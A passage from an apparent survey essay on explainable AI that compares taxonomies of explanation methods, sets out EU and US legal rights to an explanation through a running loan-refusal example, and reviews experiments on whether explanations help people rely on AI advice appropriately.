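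Schwalbe and Finzel aimed for completeness, reviewing more than 70 surveys, describing over 50 of them in detail, and merging their vocabularies into one taxonomy that follows the steps of building an explanation system. A designer first considers the problem, including the task, the type of data and how readable the model is. Next come the properties of the explanation method, such as its input, its output and whether users can interact with it. Finally, the designer chooses a way to evaluate the result. Some measures need no human judgement, some rely on people to judge the explanations, and some require testing the whole system with people using it for its real task.

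Schwalbe and Finzel write that designers should first establish what their particular use requires, but cataloguing uses and needs is outside the scope of their paper. A lender can therefore use their taxonomy to check whether a method handles credit files and whether it produces rules, but still has to work out whether rules would help a refused applicant.

Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, reviewed more than 200 articles that proposed new methods and classified the explanations as numbers, rules, text, images or a mixture. They recommend rules for developers, who want an accurate account of the model's logic. Members of the public prefer a story about which inputs mattered most. Numbers are compact, but many people find them dull and hard to understand.

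However, the format often depends on how someone presents a result rather than on the method. A lender could report Shapley values of −40 and −30 in a table, a bar chart, or the sentence "Your income counted against you most, followed by your payment history." Vilone and Longo list SHAP as numerical and LIME as mixed, although both produce a weight for each input. They also list SHAP as global, while the IBM team treats it as local. The local label fits the loan example, where the values explained one applicant's score. To describe the lender's policy, someone would have to combine the values for many applicants.

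In *GFGE* (General Framework for Generating Explanations), Zhong (2026) responds to such problems by classifying the steps of a method instead of the whole method. Each step has one of five roles: interpreting the data, reading the model itself, recording the model's outputs, carrying out additional post-hoc analysis, or selecting and wording the findings for an audience. Every claim in the explanation comes with a record of its source, assumptions and limits.

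In the loan counterfactual, stating which entries the applicant could change is data interpretation. Searching for a change that wins approval is post-hoc analysis, and noting that a higher income scores 60 is a record of an output. Telling the applicant "a higher income would have secured the loan" is the wording step. If nobody has checked whether the applicant could realistically earn more, the framework marks that as unresolved, whereas an ordinary label such as "local, post-hoc, model-agnostic" would not show that the check is missing.

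The roles also distinguish explanations that look alike, which makes it harder to mistake an approximation for the real rule. The lender's formula and the LIME surrogate are both short equations, but the formula produces the score and the surrogate only approximates it. In Zhong's framework, reading the formula is model interpretation, while fitting the surrogate is post-hoc analysis.

The evidence for the framework is thin. Zhong compared it with Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy and one other framework on three deliberately chosen methods. Zhong did all the coding alone, so we don't know whether other people would assign the same roles, and there was no study of users. Zhong accepts that the other frameworks could be extended to hold the same information. GFGE works as a checklist for missing evidence, but nobody has shown that it leads to better explanations.

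### The loan methods in one table

The table sorts the methods from the loan example by the common distinctions and by what they produce.

| Method | Stage | Access needed | Scope | Product | Result for the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the formula | Inherently interpretable | The formula | Local and global | The model's own rule | 20 points for everyone plus 10 for the job |
| LIME | Post-hoc | Inputs and outputs | Local | Surrogate | Slopes of 30, 20 and 10 |
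| Shapley values | Post-hoc | Inputs and outputs | Local | Contributions | −40, −30 and 0 against the ideal profile |
| Counterfactual | Post-hoc | Inputs and outputs | Local | An altered case | A higher income wins approval |
| Integrated gradients | Post-hoc | Internals | Local | Contributions | −40, −30 and 0 against the ideal profile |
| Influence functions | Post-hoc | Internals and training data | Local | Influential past cases | Each borrower who repaid had more influence than each who defaulted |
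| TCAV | Post-hoc | Internals | Global | Sensitivity to a chosen concept | Could test for "irregular income" |
| Sparse autoencoder | Post-hoc | Internals | Local and global | Learned concepts with labels | Could find "overdue payment" active |
| Circuit analysis | Post-hoc | Internals | One mechanism | Diagram of connected parts | One unit adds the 20-point interaction |
| Written reasoning | Unclear | A model that writes text | Local | Text | "Missed payments" |

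Eight of the ten methods are post-hoc, so that category separates few of them. The methods differ much more in what they produce, although Shapley values and integrated gradients are classified as producing the same result and differ only in the model access they need. LIME and counterfactuals need the same access but are used to answer different questions.

Sparse autoencoders fit the older categories poorly. The full list of concepts describes the whole network, but the concepts active for one applicant explain a single case, so the method is both global and local. It produces features, but they aren't inputs like income or payment history, and a person has to label them. IBM's tree has one branch for methods that learn high-level features from data and another for methods that visualise a network's layers. A sparse autoencoder partly fits both, because it learns features from the network's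 activations.

Zhong does not discuss sparse autoencoders, but the framework's rules suggest how to classify each step of using one. Training the autoencoder is post-hoc analysis because the original network doesn't use it to make predictions. Deciding that one of its numbers stands for "overdue payment" is data interpretation, and changing that number to see whether the network's answer changes is further post-hoc analysis. Classifying each step is more useful than giving the whole method a single label because one step can fail when another succeeds. For example, the autoencoder might rebuild the activations well while a researcher misinterprets one of its numbers.

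Written reasoning is even harder to classify. A reason that a language model gives after its answer looks post-hoc, but no separate method produces it. When the model writes its steps before the answer, those steps become part of the input for the answer and may affect it. Users can get such explanations without access to the model's internals, but only from a model that generates text, so the method is not model-agnostic in the way LIME is.

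Several schemes have a category for models that produce their own explanations. Arya and colleagues include written rationales in this category, and Schwalbe and Finzel list textual explanations among the outputs of such models. These categories predate today's chatbots and mostly cover systems trained to produce explanations alongside predictions. Zhong instead treats a generated reason as a candidate claim, so if a model generated the reason "missed payments", the lender would need support from another source before including it in an explanation.

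### Lists of purposes

Adadi and Berrada's 2018 survey gave four reasons for explaining a model, which Vilone and Longo (2020) summarise in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* as justifying, controlling, improving and discovering. A lender might explain its model to justify refusing a loan, to control the model by finding flaws in it, to improve its accuracy, or to discover something new about borrowers, such as that a good income matters more alongside a clean payment history.

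The list leaves out whose purpose each one is. "Justify" could mean showing the applicant that the refusal had good grounds, or helping the lender defend it to a regulator. The same explanation may not do both, because the applicant needs the facts about their own file, while the regulator may want to know how the lender treats thousands of similar applicants.

Doshi-Velez and Kim looked for a common cause behind the various purposes and argued in 2017 that people need interpretability when they cannot fully specify what they want a system to do. A lender that cared only about predicting repayment could compare predictions with outcomes and might not need explanations. But a lender also wants to treat people fairly and avoid relying on accidental patterns in old data, and it cannot list in advance every way it could fail to do so. An explanation lets someone notice when a prediction rests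 on a bad reason that no test was designed to catch.

Unlike the four-part list, this account covers when an explanation is unnecessary. It is less useful for choosing an explanation, because an incomplete goal could call for a counterfactual, a global surrogate or a search through the training data, depending on what is missing from the specification.

Lipton argued that people who ask for interpretability want different things, including trust, knowledge of causes, confidence that a model will work in new settings, useful information for human decision-makers, and fair and ethical decisions. These goals can require very different evidence. For example, LIME's slope of 30 for income shows how the lender's score changes when the income entry changes. It does not show whether giving borrowers more money would make them repay, which is a causal question about people rather than the model.

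A 2021 review by Langer and colleagues began by collecting the goals of groups with a stake in an AI system, then linked those goals to properties of explanation methods. Speith gives some examples of these links. Someone affected by a decision is likely to want a local explanation, to find out whether it was discriminatory. Regulators presumably care more about discrimination across the whole system, and developers may prefer model-specific methods that let them explore the system's internals. These expectations are sensible, but Speith describes them only as likely and does not report tests of them.

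People's roles are also an imperfect guide to what they need. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) cites Langer and colleagues' point that one person can belong to several groups and people in the same group differ in expertise and expectations. A bank employee who is refused a loan by another bank is an affected person who may understand credit models very well.

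Liao and colleagues' 2020 question bank classifies the questions people ask about AI systems. It includes questions about how a system works, why it gave an output, why it did not give another, what would happen if the input changed, and how to get a different result, as well as questions about the system's data and performance. Classifying by question leads more directly to a method. Shapley values suit a question about why the applicant scored below a reference profile, and a counterfactual suits a question about what would have changed the decision. If the question is how often the model is wrong, the lender should publish error rates, which is a matter of transparency and requires no explanation method.

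People often ask different questions about the same model, and separate answers may not agree. Müller and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether abalone, a kind of shellfish, are old enough to harvest. Developers want to know where it fails, farm staff want to know why it rejected a batch, and auditors want to check that it treats cases consistently over time. Practitioners usually run a separate method for each question. Müller and colleagues instead propose keeping one shared record that includes a readable surrogate. The surrogate must match every recorded output, and the people maintaining it revise it whenever it does not.

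The purpose of the record would determine what counts as a match. The first LIME surrogate from the loan example gets all eight decisions right but not all eight scores, so it would pass if the record contained only approvals and refusals but fail if it contained scores.

Standards bodies have also started to connect methods with purposes. In September 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC TS 6254, on explainability and interpretability (ISO, 2025). It is a technical specification, a format ISO uses for subjects still under development or not yet ready for a full international standard. According to BSI, the British standards body, it describes methods for meeting the explainability objectives of groups such as industry, policymakers and end users, and gives guidance on which methods apply to which objectives throughout a system's life cycle. Most academic taxonomies leave readers to match methods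 to objectives themselves.

### Choosing a method by its purpose

*A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022), a philosophy paper, makes the most explicit argument for making that link. It starts from the principle that people should adopt a means if and only if it serves their end. The choice of an explanation method (the instrument) then depends on what it should explain (the topic), to whom (the stakeholder) and why (the goal). A designer should first fix the goal, then identify what a particular person must understand to achieve it, and finally choose a method that produces that understanding.

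The topic and the stakeholder can each change which explanation is suitable. If a loan applicant who knows nothing about machine learning asks why the lender refused the loan, they need an account of how their file led to the decision, and a circuit diagram would be useless. If the same applicant is curious about machine learning and also asks how the network works internally, the diagram might be a good answer. Because the person is the same in both cases, Buchholz concludes that sorting explanations by stakeholder alone is not enough.

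The goal matters too, as Buchholz shows with counterfactuals. If a loan applicant accidentally swapped two digits of their salary, learning that a higher income would have secured the loan would point them to the error and give them grounds to contest the refusal. Buchholz considers counterfactuals suitable for this goal but not for telling people how to get approved in future, because counterfactuals ignore how changing one thing in the real world affects others.

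In the loan example, an applicant might follow the counterfactual by leaving a permanent job for a better-paid temporary one, and the lender would refuse the loan again. The counterfactual described the model correctly but was poor advice.

Buchholz goes further and says that people should not use counterfactuals to turn a refusal into an approval. That seems too strong, because the advice would have worked if the lender had added that the applicant must keep a permanent job, or had offered several routes to approval. The example supports the narrower conclusion that a counterfactual needs information about which changes are feasible and what else they would affect. For this case, Zhong's framework records the missing information instead of ruling out the method.

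The means-end account also explains why general legal duties are hard to turn into software. Buchholz observes that neither the EU's data protection law nor the then-draft AI Act specified exactly what people should understand. A developer could read a duty of transparency as requiring a global summary, a list of reasons or a counterfactual, and without a stated goal no one can judge which is adequate.

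The account cannot show that a method achieves its goal. It can set the aim that applicants should understand a refusal, but experiments are needed to find out whether a list of Shapley values gives them that understanding. The same limit applies to the other schemes. Speith's recommendations are reasoned judgements about what different readers need, and the IBM team's bank scenarios are illustrations. At present the schemes are more useful for ruling methods out than for choosing one. They can reliably exclude gradients for someone without access to the model, or a circuit diagram for most applicants.

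The schemes also classify methods in more detail than the settings within a method, although the settings can matter just as much. A lender could follow every scheme to the same category, choose Shapley values for good reasons, and still answer the wrong question by picking the wrong reference profile. Zhong comes closest to addressing this by requiring a record of the reference data used for each attribution. The record would let an applicant or auditor see which comparison the lender made, but someone would still have to decide which comparison the applicant was entitled to.

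## Explanations as something owed to the people a decision affects

The explanation a refused applicant should get depends on what they need it for. Wachter and colleagues named three aims for an explanation: to help people understand why a decision went against them, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what to change to get a better result next time. On this view, organisations owe explanations to the people they make decisions about, even if the organisations gain nothing by it.

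The three aims require different information. In the loan example, "your income is low and you have missed payments" helps the applicant understand the refusal, while "a higher income would have won approval" shows what to change. Neither gives grounds for a complaint unless the lender recorded the income wrongly or had no right to consider it. Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals could serve all three aims without exposing the model's internals, because counterfactuals describe how a decision depends on facts about the applicant. They wanted organisations to provide these explanations for favourable decisions as well as refusals, even when the decisions were only partly automated.

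### The argument from self-advocacy

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations of decisions that affect them. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) write that her argument rests on "informed self-advocacy", roughly the ability to look after one's own interests when dealing with institutions. People can plan around an institution's rules if they know them, and can object to a mistake if they know how the institution applied the rules to them, but people who know neither can only accept the outcome.

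One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who sued for discrimination over software that used personality tests to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. If a better test score would have led to an interview, Behm could argue that the test penalised a mental illness with no bearing on the work, and could offer reports from earlier jobs as evidence. Neither side could have spotted the problem alone, because the employer had the facts about the software while Behm had those about the illness and the earlier jobs.

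The obligation to the people a decision affects is the strongest part of the case for a right to explanation, because good average performance does not remove it. A lender may be able to show that its model is right about 95% of applicants. That is a reason to use the model, but a particular applicant still can't know from that figure whether they are among the other 5%.

### What EU law requires

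Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, as well as information about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. This right covers at least the decisions described in Article 22, which are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. When an organisation makes such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, Article 22(3) also gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

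The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71 of the GDPR, which is part of the regulation's non-binding preamble. Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to explanation. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has since largely settled the question in two cases.

The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Agencies like SCHUFA calculate scores, but lenders decide whether to grant loans, so an agency could argue that it had made no decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, reports that the court read "decision" broadly, so that a score counts as an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract.

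The second case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found CK's finances inadequate. When CK asked how it had reached that result, the agency replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the score it supplied suggested that CK's credit standing was very good.

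A court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule over the surrounding year, to check that the information was accurate.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation". The right's main purpose in automated decisions is to let people express their view and contest the outcome. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. It must do so even when the process is complex, but a complex formula or an account of every computational step is not sufficient, because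 neither is concise and intelligible.

The judges added that it might be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed with different data. This is close to a counterfactual, although the judges did not specify which differences a company should report. They also required the agency to explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score it had sent to CK.

The CJEU ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were involved, because EU law requires each case to be decided individually.

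Metikoš (2025), in a commentary titled *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the judgment a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest AI decisions. They gain a right to an understandable explanation, but not to detailed technical information, and the procedure for trade secrets is burdensome. CK's experience supports this concern. The agency's account was suspicious because it plainly contradicted the refusal. CK would have found a false but plausible explanation much harder to challenge without the sort of information on the expert's list.

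Two newer EU laws cover decisions in which people also take part. The table compares them with the GDPR and the US rule on credit refusals.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | At least fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences |
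| Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, as well as human intervention and a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems and that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
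| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit, automated or not | The specific main reasons |

Under the Consumer Credit Directive, a lender cannot avoid explaining a score by having an employee approve it. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), the directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026, so lenders have little experience with them yet.

Article 86 of the AI Act similarly covers decisions that people make with the help of AI, in areas such as recruitment and credit. It applies only "to the extent" that other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. This seems correct for ordinary consumer loans, but the directive protects only consumers, so Article 86 could still matter to a sole trader who wants a business loan.

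The AI Act originally allowed people to rely on Article 86 from 2 August 2026, but that date is now uncertain. The EU has delayed the rules for high-risk systems, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) cites Regulation 2026/1744 as amending the Act. Delaying the duties of companies that build or use high-risk systems does not by itself settle whether Article 86 is delayed too. The article covers only high-risk systems, but it is in a separate chapter on enforcement.

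### The notices that US lenders send

US lenders had to explain refusals long before they used machine learning. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give refused applicants the specific main reasons or tell them that they can request these reasons. Telling applicants only that their score was too low is not enough. The duty also covers human decisions, so applicants don't have to find out whether a model was involved.

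The notice helps applicants understand a refusal but is less useful for changing the outcome, because a list of reasons doesn't show which of them the applicant would have to fix. Unlike the Consumer Credit Directive, Regulation B also doesn't give applicants a right to have a person review the decision. However, US applicants learn about their right to an explanation from the refusal, whereas people in the EU have to know they can make an access request under the GDPR.

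*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that India's data protection law entitles people to a summary of their data and how it is processed, but not to an explanation of an automated decision.

### Who chooses the explanation

An organisation can give a true explanation and still leave out the reason that matters most. Huang and Grote describe a job applicant, Kenji, whom an employer would have hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. If the employer mentions only the experience, its explanation is true but hides the discrimination. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call such selective reporting "explanation hacking".

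This can happen even without bad intentions, because two of the aims Wachter and colleagues named can conflict. Useful advice leaves out characteristics that people can't easily change, such as race, sex and age. But those are often the characteristics that would show a decision was unlawful. Software that searches only for achievable changes will therefore never report the counterfactual Kenji needs.

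Wachter and colleagues recommended giving several counterfactuals, but a complete set may be impractically large. Huang and Grote point out that an employer might reject a black woman who would also have been rejected as a white woman or a black man, but would have been hired as a white man. To find such cases, the employer would have to test changes to several characteristics at once. Three yes-or-no characteristics can be changed, alone or together, in seven ways, and ten can be changed in 1,023.

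Huang and Grote would instead let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. Kenji could ask whether race had made a difference, and Behm could ask about the personality test. Someone who suspects a problem could test for it, which makes it harder for the organisation to avoid scrutiny by giving a convenient answer.

It is reasonable to limit the number of questions, because repeated queries can allow outsiders to reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information, and people who understand a model well may learn to game it. But people who can ask only a few questions have to know what to ask, and Behm might not have realised that the illness had affected the test result. Huang and Grote therefore also want case workers with legal, statistical and subject expertise to help. That would address the problem but make explanations much more expensive. Huang and Grote present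 the scheme as a philosophical proposal and did not test it with applicants.

### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Even an honest and relevant explanation may not show that a decision was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) judge decisions by the standards of the organisations that made them. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying. A refusal is then an error if the applicant's true circumstances imply a 90% chance but the model's estimate is 70%. It is also wrong in a stronger sense if the applicant would have repaid the loan, although nobody can observe that at the time.

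Applicants who compare explanations with common sense to find errors, as is often suggested, may not be able to tell which decision was wrong. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan might learn that someone earning £10 more a month, with an otherwise identical file, would have got it. If such similar people should receive the same decision, the lender is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be approving the other person rather than refusing the applicant.

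LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, has a similar weakness. It might show that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. If larger loans are never easier to repay, and the simple model fits well enough, the lender's model must be wrong for at least some similar cases. But this error might be too small to change any decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues also studied Anchors, a method that looks for a short rule under which the model nearly always makes the same decision in similar cases. It might find that the model refuses almost all similar applicants who have missed payments, including people whose high savings should guarantee approval. That would show that the model decides at least one case wrongly, but not necessarily the case being explained. For all three methods, they proved what can be concluded when an explanation conflicts with common sense, and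 gave counterexamples to any stronger conclusion.

These proofs favor the explanation methods by assuming that the applicant's common sense is correct. But they concern evidence strong enough to reverse a decision, while Huang and Grote think information supports a challenge if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. A strange counterfactual might meet that lower standard, although Freiesleben and colleagues consider it a very weak signal because most models make errors somewhere.

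Freiesleben and colleagues also deliberately leave discrimination out of their proofs. If changing only an applicant's race would have changed the decision, the applicant has grounds for complaint no matter how accurate the prediction was. Counterfactuals are therefore more useful for showing that a lender used a forbidden reason than that it misjudged someone's ability to repay.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence for challenging a misjudgement. One is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make some arbitrary choices during training, and other reasonable choices would have produced models that perform about as well overall but treat some individuals differently. Suppose 100 such models assess a loan applicant, and 70 refuse the loan while 30 approve it. At least 30 models are wrong whichever decision is correct, so a model picked at random has at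 least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

That figure describes the reliability of the lender's procedure, not the probability that this refusal was a mistake. If refusal is the correct decision, all 70 models that refused are right. This much disagreement is a good reason for a person to look at the file, but it doesn't justify approving the loan automatically.

People can challenge a decision more directly when it is based on wrong data. If the lender in the loan example had recorded a high income as low, correcting the entry would raise the score from 30 to 60 and reverse the refusal. A counterfactual might reveal the error, but only if it was about income. Huang and Grote argue that it is simpler to show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct. The CJEU noted that the opening words of Article 15(1) already give people access to their data so that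 they can check it.

The last kind of evidence is a relevant fact that was missing from the model's inputs. If software flags a student's essay for suspected cheating, the student might produce earlier drafts. These are grounds for a different decision even if the software's assessment of the submitted text was reasonable. No explanation of the model could have supplied the drafts, because the model never received them.

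Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all this evidence. The right to express a view could include submitting new facts, and recital 71 calls on organisations to correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. The argument is persuasive for new facts and access to recorded data, but less well supported for rival models, which the Dun & Bradstreet judgment does not mention. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that training several models and answering every submission could be costly, but say that an organisation unable to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision.

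### Explaining a decision or justifying it

Górski instead objects that most people cannot use the output of explanation methods at all. A lender might send an applicant a list of numerical weights and claim to have met its legal duty. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction", meaning that the lender complies on paper but gives the applicant nothing to act on. In studies that Górski cites, lawyers did not know what to make of passages highlighted by explanation software, and tax lawyers found such explanations quite unlike the arguments they normally worked with.

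Górski's alternative is a justification. People expect a judge to set out the facts, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them to the decision, not to describe the brain activity that produced it. A judge who relies on an expert must also do more than report the expert's conclusion. Similarly, a bank that relies on a credit score should explain why the score is relevant and how it affected the outcome.

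The bank might justify rejecting the loan applicant by saying that it lends only to people likely to repay, that low income and missed payments made repayment less likely, and that the applicant's permanent job did not make up for these. The applicant could dispute each part of this argument, for instance by replying that the payments were late because of a bank error.

*Dun & Bradstreet* already answers part of Górski's complaint, since the judges ruled that a complex formula alone is not an adequate explanation. But they also required companies to explain the procedure they "actually applied", which points to a weakness in the comparison with judges. A bank could write a sensible justification for a refusal after the fact that had little to do with how its model produced the score. Applicants therefore need a justification that matches the model's behaviour.

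Górski suggests that a language model could write justifications from the case file and the results of explanation methods, with expert rules to guard against invented facts. This would make the justifications easier to read, but someone would still have to check them against the model being explained.

*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) proposes another solution, in which explanations set out claims, the reasons for them and the exceptions that would defeat them. An applicant could then contest a refusal by showing that an exception applied. This format suits a system that already reasons with such arguments. For a neural network, it has the same problem as any other justification written after the decision.

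Researchers have not yet done much to help lenders choose a method that satisfies the law. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber reviewed academic work that tries to connect law with explainable AI and, according to SmarterArticles, found that it mostly fails to do so. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) is one attempt, and it ranks methods by how well their properties match what a legal expert on the team identified as the Act's requirements for explanations. The ranking could help a lender rule out unsuitable methods, but a high rank does not show that a refused applicant would understand the explanation.

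### Whether individuals should carry the burden

Edwards and Veale argued in 2017 that a right to explanation was probably not the best remedy for harmful algorithms. They worried about a "transparency fallacy", in which lawmakers give people information and assume they have the time, money and expertise to use it. They placed more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as rights to delete or move personal data, certification, and duties to assess risks before using a system. CK's case supports their concern, since it took a regulator, two Austrian courts and the CJEU to establish what the agency owed CK over a €10 contract.

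Huang and Grote report that other critics argue a right to explanation sets a higher standard for algorithms than for human officials, who often give vague reasons. But lawmakers can apply the same duty to both, as the US rule on credit refusals does. If human decision-makers fail to give useful reasons, that is at least as good an argument for asking more of them as for asking less of companies that use models.

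Some critics would rather have independent institutions check the safety of models, much as regulators do with medicines. Huang and Grote object that this would leave the people affected with no part in the process. Inspections and explanations also catch different mistakes. An inspector with thousands of records can find that a model is unfair to older applicants, which one applicant could hardly prove. But the inspector is unlikely to notice that a debt in one applicant's file belongs to someone else with the same name.

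## Explanations as a guide to when to rely on AI

A loan officer who read that file might notice the stranger's debt and correct the decision before the lender sent a refusal. Many researchers and regulators want explanations mainly for people such as loan officers, doctors and judges, who get advice from an AI system and make the final decision. On this view, an explanation should help them tell good advice from bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, describe the hope that users will become sceptical when an explanation doesn't "make sense". The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

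An explanation meant to guide reliance on AI has to improve people's decisions by helping them follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often. Researchers can test whether it does. Not every explanation has to meet this requirement, since an organisation might owe an applicant an explanation even if it changes nothing.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

Trust is a willingness to depend on a system, while reliance is what a person does with its advice. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows correct advice and overrides wrong advice. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

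Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications with help from a model that is right about 75 of them. The table shows what might happen as the officer's trust in the model grows.

| Officer | Right advice (75 cases) | Wrong advice (25 cases) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | Follows 70, overrides 5 | Follows 5, overrides 20 | 90 |
| More trusting | Follows 73, overrides 2 | Follows 13, overrides 12 | 85 |
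| Completely trusting | Follows 75 | Follows 25 | 75 |

The selective officer outperforms the model, but the more trusting officer loses that advantage by accepting three more good recommendations and eight more bad ones.

More trust can also improve decisions without making anyone better at spotting mistakes. An officer who follows a random 60% of the advice will be correct in about 45 of the 75 cases where the model is right and 10 of the 25 where it is wrong, or 55 in total. If the officer follows a random 80% instead, the total rises to 65. A rise in overall accuracy therefore doesn't prove that an explanation helped people tell right advice from wrong. To test that, researchers have to measure separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

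Many studies instead measure people's opinions of an explanation. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, cite a review that found questionnaires mainly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heatmaps highly for trust and understandability. Those ratings don't measure whether the heatmaps would help a clinician reject a wrong diagnosis.

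### Experiments up to 2024

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple linear model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

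In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They also reported more confidence in its predictions than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula, but they didn't follow those predictions any more closely.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't, and the same happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median. Seeing a short formula did help people understand the model.

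Bansal and colleagues pointed out a weakness in earlier studies that had found benefits from explanations. The AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the participants, who could improve just by agreeing with it more. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with AI help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that people had a chance to improve on the AI. They recruited 1,626 participants, who either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for an answer.

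On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer scored 88%, which was not significantly different. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommendation raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could already spot the AI's mistakes on that task, which may be why the explanations didn't mislead them.

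Professional expertise did not solve the problem in an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to use descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with respiratory failure to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. About half saw heatmaps of the areas that had most influenced the AI. Some AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

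The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. With the standard model, they scored 75.9% without heatmaps and 77.4% with them. The biased models reduced their accuracy to 61.7% without heatmaps and 63.9% with them. This difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain.

The heatmaps contained evidence of the bias. The University of Michigan reports that they highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it shows about the model.

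*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Providing explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. Results varied widely between experiments, so this average does not rule out benefits in particular settings.

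### Trials and meta-analyses since 2025

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles, is the most direct recent summary of the evidence. People given AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no help, but they did only slightly better than people given AI advice alone, a comparison based on 7,706 participants. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or example) made no significant difference.

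The choice of comparison can make explanations look more useful than they are. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), 121 participants identified 10% of ill patients with a standard clinical rule and 60% to 62% with AI. But one of the three AI groups saw information about the model's performance instead of an explanation of its advice, and all three did about equally well. The AI's advice is therefore more likely than the explanations to have caused the improvement.

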